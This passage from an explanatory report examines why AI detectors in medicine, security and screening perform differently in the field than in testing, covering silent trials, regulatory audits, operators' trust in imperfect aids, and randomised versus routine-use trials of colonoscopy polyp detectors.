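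Labelling a small random sample avoids these assumptions, but works much better for alarms than for misses. In the earlier example, there were 978 alarms per 10,000 patients in the field, and 25 tumours among the 9,022 patients without an alarm. Checking 300 alarms would give a good estimate of how many are real, but checking 300 of the other patients would find fewer than one missed tumour on average.

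### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the detector runs on live cases but its output stays hidden. This comes closest to field conditions without affecting anyone. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that the data then include the real mix of cases, variation in how staff acquire images, and workflow, all of which old collections may lack.

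*The silent trial* describes a model built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC was originally 0.90, but in the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys differed from those in the original data, and that the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent sets of silent-trial data.

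None of the three changes sounds dramatic, and a developer designing a stress test might easily have thought of blur and noise but not file formats. If clinicians had started using the first version, they might have concluded that the model was useless, even though most of its lost performance could be recovered.

Silent trials can also expose mistakes in the original test. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of a developer who excluded patients using information that becomes available only after the model must make its prediction. For instance, a developer might have excluded every patient whose diagnosis remained uncertain, but a live system can't exclude them because nobody knows yet who they are.

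Hospitals may find a silent trial easier to approve than a trial that changes care. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a team in Britain's National Health Service ran a detector in shadow mode, with no change to existing work, so the hospital's governance staff could approve the project as a service evaluation. The team used the results to choose the detector's settings and prepare its safety documents.

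Silent trials are slow when targets are rare. Even after 10,000 patients, 100 of them with tumours, a measured hit rate of 84% would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. A trial at one hospital provides good evidence of how the system will perform there, at least until something changes, but a developer needs trials at several hospitals to calculate a prediction interval for the next customer.

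Researchers also use the term "silent trial" loosely. Adelaide University led *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. According to the university's summary, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found huge variation in methods and measures and a lack of clear guidelines. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, reaches a similar conclusion. A buyer who hears that a detector has "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask how many patients and hospitals took part and how the researchers established the true diagnoses.

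### What developers do in practice

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks or explains alerts for security analysts, and found that only a small subset drew their evidence from live operations. They graded that evidence highest, followed by public benchmarks and detailed simulations, then small or artificial datasets. They did not separately check how consistently they assigned the grades, but they would have to have misgraded many studies to reverse the result.

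The benchmarks may also contain far too many attacks, which would make filters look more precise than they are. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

Medical devices are better documented, because manufacturers in the United States need authorisation from the FDA, which publishes summaries of the evidence. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. Manufacturers had tested 33 of them (5%) prospectively, meaning on new cases as they arose instead of on old records. Testing included a human in the loop for 56 devices (8%). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites another review, which covered 903 AI devices approved up to August 2024 in all branches of medicine. That review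 found that 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study, and that only 8% of the investigations were prospective and 2% were randomised trials.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the latest of these audits, covers devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 and gives its main result in its title. The researchers used automated searches of the medical literature to find outcome studies and followed links in FDA's summaries to find trials, so they may have missed some. Testing patient outcomes is also a more demanding standard than estimating variability requires. A manufacturer could measure a detector's hit rate at 30 hospitals, and so get a good estimate of how much it varies, without following any patients to see whether the detector helped them.

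The number of test sites would be more informative about the spread. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* shows that a language model can extract this number from public FDA documents, with results that matched human readers' for 82% of devices. An earlier manual review of 130 devices had found few prospective or multi-site studies, so the researchers had people label 78 more devices to test the method properly. If few manufacturers test at more than one site, few can calculate a prediction interval, because a single site gives no standard deviation between sites.

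These audits cover only the evidence that manufacturers made public. Some manufacturers may have run more tests without publishing the results, and a regulator's summary doesn't record what the engineers believed.

Most studies that ask practitioners directly concern a later stage, when models are already in use. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) interviewed 18 engineers about running and maintaining these models. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed machine-learning engineers, software developers and others about how they monitor them. Neither sample closely resembles the people who make baggage scanners. The 18 engineers were recruited through the researchers' professional contacts and open calls on Discord, Slack and Twitter, and their jobs included regular retraining. In the survey, 44% of responses about where models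 run were managed cloud services, and only 6% were devices such as phones. An engineer who can update a cloud model every week has less need for an accurate forecast of real-world variability than a manufacturer whose scanner will be used in an airport for years.

*Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes algorithmic decision support as a chain of human choices, many of which nobody writes down. Someone decides whether to use three months of data or ten years, whether to include rural areas, whether to leave out weekends and holidays, and which cases to remove as outliers. Analysts often make these choices without checking how each one affects the result.

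Many of these choices can also remove variation. Suppose the developer in the five-hospital example drops the hospital with a 76% hit rate because its scanner is old. The mean hit rate rises from 86% to 88.5%, and the lower limit of the prediction interval rises from 67% to 76%. The excluded hospital now lies just outside the range in which 95% of new hospitals should fall. Dropping it might be right if no customer has such a scanner, but the final report may not mention the exclusion.

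Different analysts also make different choices. Meyer cites a study in which 29 groups used the same football data to test whether players with darker skin get more red cards. About two-thirds of the groups found a statistically significant effect. In a similar study of brain scans, 70 groups all used different procedures and reached very different results. A developer with one team of analysts sees only one of the possible answers, and the intervals that team reports don't include the variation between analysts.

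### Why estimates might be too narrow

One explanation comes from psychology. Kareev, Arnon and Horwitz-Zeliger (2002) found in *On the Misperception of Variability* that people infer too little spread from small samples. When people are asked for a range that probably contains an unknown quantity, they also give ranges that are too narrow. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) argue in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* that this happens because people treat the sample they know as an accurate picture of the whole.

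Developers can easily underestimate variability when they have results from only a few hospitals. If hit rates follow a bell curve, the standard deviation calculated from five hospitals is below the true one about 59% of the time. Most samples of five contain no extreme hospital, and the high estimates from the few that do offset the low ones only on average. A developer who expected every new hospital to fall between the lowest result so far (76%) and the highest (92%) would be wrong one time in three.

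It is reasonable to infer that developers underestimate variability for the same reason, but the experiments did not ask developers to predict how much hospitals or roads differ. No published study appears to compare developers' own estimates of variability with the variability later found in the field. Developers might estimate better than the people in the experiments did, because they can calculate an interval instead of guessing, and some have long experience of disappointing installations.

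Cost could lead developers to run the same narrow tests even if they judge variability correctly. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on developing AI that improves patients' health, notes that prospective validation is expensive, especially in randomised trials. In the five-hospital example, testing at ten hospitals instead of five raises the lower limit of the prediction interval only from 67% to 71%, and a developer could decide that this wasn't worth the money.

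Many developers also can't get real-world data. Choong and colleagues say that enough real data is exceedingly difficult to obtain in sensitive fields, so developers train and test on simplified data instead. In defence, *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that companies hold training and test data that the Department of Defense may not be able to see, while the department has mission data that it may be unable to share for security reasons. The contractor's tests and the government's later tests also have different aims and levels of realism. The contractor may therefore have to guess how variable real conditions are, even when someone in the government knows.

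Sellers also have a commercial reason to report an average without a range. A high average on the data sheet helps them sell the product, and printing "67% to 100%" beside it may lose them a sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercially available products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and eight had a single validation study. Of the 131 studies found, only 50 (38%) were independent of the manufacturer. Manufacturers were therefore involved in most of the evidence that a buyer could read, though this doesn't show that those studies were wrong.

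Regulation gives manufacturers little reason to run large field studies. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 96.2% went through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a company that can enter the market this way, a large field study is a voluntary expense that its competitors might not take on.

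Meyer adds that analysts have put a lot of work into a system and usually want it to succeed. Even without lying, they may keep adjusting the analysis until the results match their expectations, and then present those results in the most favourable way.

These explanations are compatible, and the audits can't distinguish between them. A fairly inexpensive direct test would be for developers to write down a 95% prediction interval for the hit rate at new sites before release, and for someone independent to compare it with the results later. If the intervals were accurate, about one site in twenty would fall outside them. If far more did, developers would be misjudging the spread or working from unrepresentative sites, and a list of the sites they had used would help to show which. If the private intervals were accurate but the data sheets gave only averages, the problem would be what companies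 choose to publish.

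## Experiments with operators whose aid is less reliable than they believe

Operators learn how good a detector is from its data sheet, from training and from using it. When conditions in the field vary more than the developer assumed, the data sheet overstates the detector's performance. In the earlier calculation, a radiologist who believed the data sheet gave each alarm 1.6 times the weight it deserved. That calculation was based on the assumptions that she trusted the figures, acted on them exactly and never learned that they were wrong. In psychology experiments that bear on these three assumptions, people behave rather differently. The machine in these experiments is usually called an aid, and is often just a program that gives correct answers at a rate the experimenter has chosen.

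### A wrong figure on the data sheet

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people two tasks at once, with help from an aid that was right 75% of the time. They told some participants that it was right 90% of the time, others 75% and others 60%. They ran the experiment once over two days and again over four days.

At first, people believed the reliability figure they had heard. After the first day, the estimates of those who had heard 90% no longer differed detectably from the aid's true reliability. Those who had heard 60% still underestimated it when the experiments ended. But the groups differed little in how much they used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or rose with experience.

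In theory, the false figures should have strongly affected how people used the aid. If the aid's errors are evenly split between false alarms and misses, someone who believes it is 90% reliable should give its advice twice the weight that 75% reliability warrants, and someone who believes it is 60% reliable should give it little more than a third of the weight warranted at 75%. People's stated beliefs about an aid may be only loosely related to what they do. The experiments may also have been too small to reveal moderate differences in use, so they don't show that a false data sheet is harmless.

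It is reassuring that operators quickly corrected the 90% figure, but this probably depends on how often they can see the aid make errors. Operators soon notice an exaggerated claim if the aid is wrong one time in four. But a tumour that both the detector and the radiologist miss may not be found for years, and the radiologist may never hear of it.

### Reliability that changes without warning

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) studied how people track changes in an aid's reliability. Students at the University of Western Australia classified vessels on a simulated maritime display using written rules. They chose a classification, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be correct next time.

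In one experiment, the aid was right on 90% of the first 40 vessels for some students and on 60% for others. It was then right on 75% of the remaining 80 for everyone, and nobody told the students about the change. On average, their estimates of the aid's accuracy moved towards the true figure with a lag and never fully reached it. Students who had started with the 90% aid therefore trusted it too much for a while, and those who had started with the 60% aid trusted it too little.

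Two further experiments used larger changes in reliability. In one, reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels. In the other, the students heard at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. It performed at that level for 40 vessels, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and then recovered. In all three experiments, the aid's latest success or failure had a large effect on the next estimate.

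A simple learning rule reproduces much of this behaviour:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)

Suppose an operator updates their estimate of an aid's reliability after each result, moving it a fixed fraction of the way toward 100% if the aid was right and toward 0% if it was wrong. This fraction is the learning rate. If the rate is 0.05 and the operator believes the aid is 90% reliable when its reliability has fallen to 75%, on average half the gap remains after 14 results and a tenth after 45. A higher rate would close the gap sooner, but each error would change the estimate more. One error lowers an estimate of 90% to 85.5% at a rate of 0.05 and to 63% at a rate of 0.3.

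Researchers fitted several learning rules to the students' estimates, and a two-speed rule fitted best overall. Under this rule, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and one that changes quickly, and switches to the fast one when the two are far apart. But among students whose estimates clearly favoured one rule, between 7% and 47%, depending on the experimental condition, were best described by a rule with no learning. This was especially common when reliability dipped only from 90% to 70%, which is worrying because a change of hospital or camera might cause a dip of about that size. However, some of these students were earning course credit and may not have reacted because they were bored.

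These students also saw the correct answer after every vessel, which few operators do. A radiologist usually finds out whether an alarm was real, because the patient has further tests, but she rarely finds out whether the aid was correct when it gave no alarm. She could therefore notice a rise in false alarms within weeks and remain unaware that the hit rate had fallen.

Without such feedback, people may trust an aid more when they should trust it less. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, ran a randomised experiment in which some cases differed from the data used to train a machine-learning model. People relied on the model more for these unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones, plausibly because they also found them harder and so were less sure of their own answers. Warning them that the model's performance might vary between kinds of data reduced this overreliance, but letting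 them look at charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

### People who would do better to obey

People can overtrust an aid, but they also underuse good advice. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured this underuse in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 people, participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in pictures where the split was 52% to 48%. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the instructions told participants this percentage. Participants alone had a d′ of about 2, so they and the aid happen to match the radiologist and detector of the running example under test conditions.

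The aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence in the first and third experiments, but only a colour in the second. In the third, people also gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one. The table shows how much the aid raised people's d′ and how far they fell short of three standards.

| Change or shortfall in d′ | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
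| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from having the aid | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Shortfall from following the better of person and aid | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shortfall from the best use of a bare colour | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Shortfall from the best use of the aid's full evidence | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the aid. They would have reached 93% by always copying its answer. In the third experiment, the shortfall from always copying the aid was similar in size to the one in the second, but it was just too uncertain to count as established. Neither the evidence ratings nor the points helped noticeably.

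Bartlett and McCarley's figures show that participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction after each answer from the aid, but only about half as far as they should have. This explains only part of the loss, because a person with a d′ of 2 who consistently gave the advice half its proper weight would be right 93% of the time, as often as the aid alone. The remaining loss of three percentage points may have arisen because people followed the aid on some pictures and ignored it on similar ones. Differences between participants could also contribute.

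This undertrust can partly cancel the effect of an exaggerated data sheet. Suppose the radiologist believes the test figures but, like these participants, gives alarms only half the weight those figures justify. In the ordinary field case, she gives alarms about 80% of their proper weight, so she still trusts the detector slightly too little. At the much worse site, where the detector's d′ is 1, she gives them about 1.7 times their proper weight. A mildly optimistic data sheet might therefore do no harm to a habitually sceptical user, but a badly wrong one still would.

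Relying on this would be unwise, because the participants were mostly students looking at dots for 45 minutes, and a strong aid gives more opportunity for underuse than a weak one. Kong and colleagues estimated that online workers gave chatbots' advice about a quarter of its proper weight, which suggests that underuse is not limited to dots, but it also varies from task to task.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

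In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with the patient's readings annotated by AI, or with both.

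The researchers measured how well participants' concern ratings separated patients who were heading for an emergency from those who were not, and they summarise the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A loss of 100% means the ratings no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger loss means participants were on average more worried about the patients who were not heading for an emergency.

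Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. Annotations alone had similar but weaker effects, both helpful and harmful. Some cases were hard for the algorithm but easy for participants without AI, and a misleading prediction made participants misjudge those too. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell which predictions were wrong.

Whether this amounts to overtrust depends on how often the tool misleads in ordinary use. If it almost never does, a nurse can sensibly follow it even though doing so will sometimes lead to serious errors. The strongest sign of overtrust comes from the easy cases, where participants should have given more weight to their own evidence. As a rough guide, if every prediction were either as good as the best in the study (a gain of about 60%) or as bad as the worst (a loss of about 108%), the tool would help on average as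 long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were misleading. Even then, a hospital might reject the tool after looking at which patients were harmed.

The result is compatible with the dots experiment, although people followed bad advice in one and ignored good advice in the other. Someone who can't tell when an aid is wrong will sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes overrule good advice. Training that only makes people trust the aid more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

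The percentages describe the extremes of the tool's performance, not a typical shift. Few participants were qualified nurses, so the study provides little evidence about experienced ones. Morey and his colleagues developed the testing method they used and are creating software for it, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### Checking a face-recognition match

An operator who doesn't trust a detector at all can also miss its errors, because some cases fool both. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, studied this with face recognition, in which an algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs that four commercial algorithms would wrongly match. Each volunteer saw twelve pairs chosen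 with one of the algorithms, nine of different people and three of the same person.

The researchers sorted the false matches by how strict the threshold would have to be to reject them. The easier ones had scores that an algorithm would give to between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The hardest had scores reached by only one in 100,000 to one in a million. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the easier false matches and 21% of the hardest, so their error rate more than doubled, and their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, although the researchers write in their discussion that it fell by more than half.

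The difficulty also depended on the algorithm. All four were about equally accurate on their own, missing no more than 1% of genuine matches at any setting, so a buyer comparing only their error rates would see almost no difference. But judging by their d′ and response bias, the volunteers accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last.

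As the threshold rises, the false matches that remain are increasingly pairs of people who look alike, so reviewers tend to make the same errors as the algorithm and a second look adds less. Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter security settings therefore make human oversight harder. Reviewers do catch a smaller share of the false matches at stricter settings, but far fewer get through in total. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people. With the threshold set at one false match per 1,000 comparisons, it sends reviewers 1,000 false matches, and at the volunteers' error rates about 88 get through. With the threshold at one per 100,000, it sends ten, and two or three get through.

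These error rates are probably higher than untrained people would have on typical false matches, since the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band. But every photograph was of good quality, with a neutral expression and a plain background, and images in use are often worse. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, if "I am not sure" is counted as a rejection. Those were the lowest-scoring genuine pairs available, and the nine-to-three mix may have encouraged people to answer "different". Even so, human reviewers clearly reject some people who are who they say they are.

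The volunteers never saw the algorithm's result, so none of these errors came from trusting it too much. An officer who reads "match" on the screen before looking at the faces might accept more false matches than the volunteers did, while trained examiners would probably accept fewer.

### What to tell operators about reliability

The usual remedy for misplaced trust is to tell operators how reliable the detector is. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and in *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) suspected that the results differed because researchers had disclosed different kinds of information. In one study they review, people used an imperfect device to tell friendly soldiers from enemies, and knowing how often its "unknown" signal was right improved their trust in it and reliance on it. In another, telling people roughly what share of faults a monitoring system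 would correct had no evident benefit. Rings on a simulated sonar display that showed the probability of a target did not help people tell targets from noise.

Du and colleagues compared three forms of disclosure among 60 university students. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while looking for a person in drone photographs. They could see only one display at a time, so they lost points on the joystick task by checking the photographs. A detector gave a spoken "Danger" alert when it found someone and was otherwise silent. Each participant completed 50 rounds with a weaker detector (d′ = 1.5) and 50 with a stronger one (d′ = 3). Thirty percent of the rounds contained a threat.

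One group learned the predictive values, which are the chance of a threat after an alarm and the chance of no threat after silence. A second group learned the overall share of correct answers. A third learned the hit rate and the share of harmless cases on which the detector stays silent, the figures that usually appear on a data sheet. The maximum total score in the table is 15.

| Figures disclosed | Silences accepted unchecked, weaker detector | Silences accepted unchecked, stronger detector | Total score, weaker detector | Total score, stronger detector |
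| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall share correct | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit rate and correct silences | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

Total scores were 7% to 10% higher with predictive values than with the data-sheet figures. The gain came from the joystick task, because people spent less time on photographs that the detector had correctly not flagged. Their accuracy in finding threats was about the same whatever they were told about the detector. They got 84% to 86% of rounds right with the weaker detector and 90% to 91% with the stronger one.

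Du and colleagues also argue that predictive values led to more appropriate behaviour, but their standard is doubtful. They reason that if silence is right 97% of the time, an operator should check about 3% of silences. But the operator doesn't know which 3% to check. With no other information, the best policy is to check every silence or none, depending on how the burden of checking compares with the harm from a missed threat. The higher total scores are better evidence that predictive values helped.

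No participant knew at the start that 30% of rounds contained a threat, so the third group couldn't at first calculate the predictive values from their own figures. They therefore had less usable information, and in a less convenient form. A fairer comparison would tell everyone the prevalence and also try plain counts, such as "of 24 alarms, 13 were real", which other studies suggest people handle better than percentages.

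A practical drawback of predictive values is that a developer can't print one figure for all customers. An alarm from the weaker detector was right 54% of the time in the experiment. If only 1% of rounds contained a threat, the same detector's alarms would be right about 3% of the time. Each site has to calculate the figure from its own prevalence and error rates, and update it when either changes. If a site copies the figure from a test with many added targets, its operators will get a number that is easy to use but very misleading.

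Operators who get prompt feedback can learn much about their aid's reliability by themselves. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that the more often alarms were right, the more often people accepted them without checking, and that the same was true of silences. In his own experiment, 125 people across five levels of detector performance adjusted separately to alarms and silences and moved towards the strategy he had calculated as best. In another, people who received reliability figures adjusted only slightly faster than those who didn't. Such figures seem most useful where feedback is slow or missing, but a wrong figure would also go uncorrected longest there.

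### How the laboratory changes behaviour

Targets were far more common in most of these experiments than they are at an airport or a screening clinic. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A laboratory test with many targets can therefore make operators look more watchful than they would be at work.

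People who miss rare targets are not necessarily careless. Under signal detection theory, the best cutoff for a person with a d′ of 2 rises by 2.3 standard deviations when targets go from half of all cases to one in a hundred, if the harm from each kind of error stays the same, so demanding more evidence is optimal. But in real screening a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and an operator who has seen only harmless cases all week may raise the cutoff too far.

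People can also do worse in a study than in their normal work. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine radiologists to reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists had done better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. The laboratory set contained extra cancers, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Consequences and surroundings may matter as much as prevalence, and it is hard to predict whether a study will overstate or understate performance in use.

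An experiment's design can also change how closely people follow an aid. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, give the example of a Wisconsin trial that showed a judge a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and hid it for the rest. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might largely ignore a score that is available only half the time. The trial would then underestimate how much the score affects decisions when it is always available.

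Raji and Liu also model people who follow fewer warnings as the number of warnings grows, and people who follow an aid less after seeing it make mistakes. Either behavior would make a test with many real targets unrepresentative of a clinic where most alarms are false. They used mathematics and simulations based on the Wisconsin data and made no new observations of judges, so their work shows how the bias could arise but not how large it is.

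Time is another limitation. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. They separate the immediate effect, when someone first receives advice, from the habituation effect, which is the change that comes with continued use:

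total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

If an aid raises correct decisions by six percentage points on the first day and habituation later reduces that gain by four, a one-day study would show a gain of six points when the lasting benefit is two. Habituation can also be positive, for example if operators gradually learn when to overrule the aid. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the aid after long use with people who never had it. They recommend starting and stopping the aid at different times for different operators, while some always have it and others never do. The experiments above were all much shorter than months of daily use. The nurses and nursing students judged ten cases each, and the face reviewers saw twelve pairs.

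A more basic problem is that many experiments give participants too little information for their decisions to be judged wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 39 that claimed to have found flawed human decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best answer.

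Their example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. Participants know that the model is 80% accurate and that each bad decision costs them 50 cents, but not how many flights are late. Suppose the model is equally accurate for late and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay is right 80% of the time and people should avoid the flight. If a tenth are late, it is right only 31% of the time and they should book. A researcher who sees someone follow the prediction can't call it overreliance, because the participant had no way of knowing how common delays were.

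This objection applies to claims about bias, not to measurements of performance. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew the aid's accuracy and got feedback on every picture, so missing information is unlikely to explain why they were less accurate than the aid. The participants who followed misleading predictions about intensive-care patients judged those patients less accurately, even if following the predictions was reasonable given what they knew.

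## Field trials of detectors in clinics

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested detectors both in randomised trials and in routine use. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to be examined with or without the detector, so other differences between the groups should even out. In a study of routine use, clinicians use the detector as they please, and researchers compare the results of patients examined with it and without it. When trials show a benefit and studies of routine use don't, the detector may help less in ordinary practice, or one of the comparisons may be unfair.

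### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The detector draws a box around anything in the video that resembles a polyp while the endoscopist is looking, so this is concurrent reading. Researchers usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. This rate depends on how common adenomas are among the patients as well as on skill. It isn't a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma.

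In randomised trials, detectors improved detection on average. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which detectors raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In some of these trials, patients had two colonoscopies in a row, and detectors reduced the share of adenomas missed the first time from 35% to 16%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and found relative gains of 15% to 26% for three commercial products.

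Patel, Mori and colleagues (2024), in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, pooled non-randomised studies instead and found no improvement. The medical news site MDedge reports that the analysis covered eight studies and 9,782 patients. Patel and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low because the results varied widely between studies and the studies were not randomised.

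A small change in the mix of patients could hide a gain in detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of Norwegian patients who came for surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 10 of every 100 patients at a clinic had inflammatory bowel disease instead of coming for surveillance, its detection rate would fall by four percentage points, half the average gain in the trials.

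Such bias can work in either direction. If the mix improves just as a detector arrives, a before-and-after study will credit the detector.

*A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* found that the detection rate of three endoscopists at a rural medical centre rose from 30.1% to 35.8%, but other changes over the same period could account for some or all of the rise.

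### Why the colonoscopy results disagree

Several randomised trials also found no gain, so bias in the non-randomised studies can't be the whole explanation. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) tested a detector with experienced endoscopists at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a trial with ten examiners, each with more than ten years of experience. A third trial is in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, a collection of research abstracts. The table adds a rough 95% confidence interval for each difference, calculated from the published rates.

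| Trial | Patients | Detection rate without detector | Detection rate with detector | Interval for the difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maas and colleagues | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% | −8 to +9 |
| Private practices | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% | −5 to +8 |
| *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* | 1,373 | 53.9% | 54.7% | −4 to +6 |

These trials are fairly small, and among some fifty trials a few would show no gain by chance. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports a larger trial that randomly assigned 3,213 people with a positive stool test and found no difference in the adenoma detection rate. Chance is a poor explanation for that result, because a trial of that size would almost certainly have detected a gain of eight points.

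Patel and colleagues suspect that motivation inflates the results of many trials. Endoscopists can see whether the detector is on, and those who want it to succeed may search harder when it is. Routine use removes the pressure to demonstrate a benefit. But endoscopists in the trials that found no gain could also see when the detector was on, so a lack of blinding doesn't reliably produce a gain. For motivation to explain the mixed results, endoscopists' enthusiasm would have to vary from trial to trial, and nobody seems to have measured it.

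Another possibility is that endoscopists in routine practice ignore the detector or leave it off. According to The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe*, Patel and colleagues thought the lack of both benefit and harm might point to underuse. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists found the sound signal disturbing. But underuse doesn't explain the results in the table very well. In the trial with 1,373 patients, endoscopists found serrated lesions, another kind of polyp that can lead to cancer, in 9.0% of patients with the detector and 6.0% without. Maas and colleagues also found more serrated lesions with the detector. The endoscopists were apparently responding to the detector's boxes, even though the boxes didn't lead them to more adenomas.

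Endoscopists who gained little from a detector may have had few adenomas left to find. The trial with 1,373 patients had a baseline detection rate of 53.9%, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* argues that a detector's value depends on baseline performance. But the private practices had a baseline of only 32.9%, below the average in the 44 trials, and still gained little. The rate depends on the patients, so a low rate doesn't prove that the endoscopist is missing many adenomas.

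Experience seems to be a better guide to who benefits from a detector. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detector. Among the seven who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the detector. Among the six more experienced endoscopists, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that chance could easily explain. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, also supports a benefit for novices.

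The Norwegian endoscopists judged polyp size themselves, so some of the gain could come from novices who saw the detector's box and recorded a 4 mm polyp as 5 mm. Studies also disagree about how experience affects the benefit from AI. *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* found that a broader quality-control system helped endoscopists with low and moderate detection rates, but it also cites a study in which experts benefited more from AI.

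If experience does affect how much a detector helps, the shape of the bowel may be part of the reason. A detector can flag only what appears on the screen. Novices may overlook polyps in plain view, whereas the polyps that experts miss may be mostly hidden from the camera behind folds. Alarms would then help novices much more, even if the detector performed identically for both groups.

### Unaided detection after using a detector

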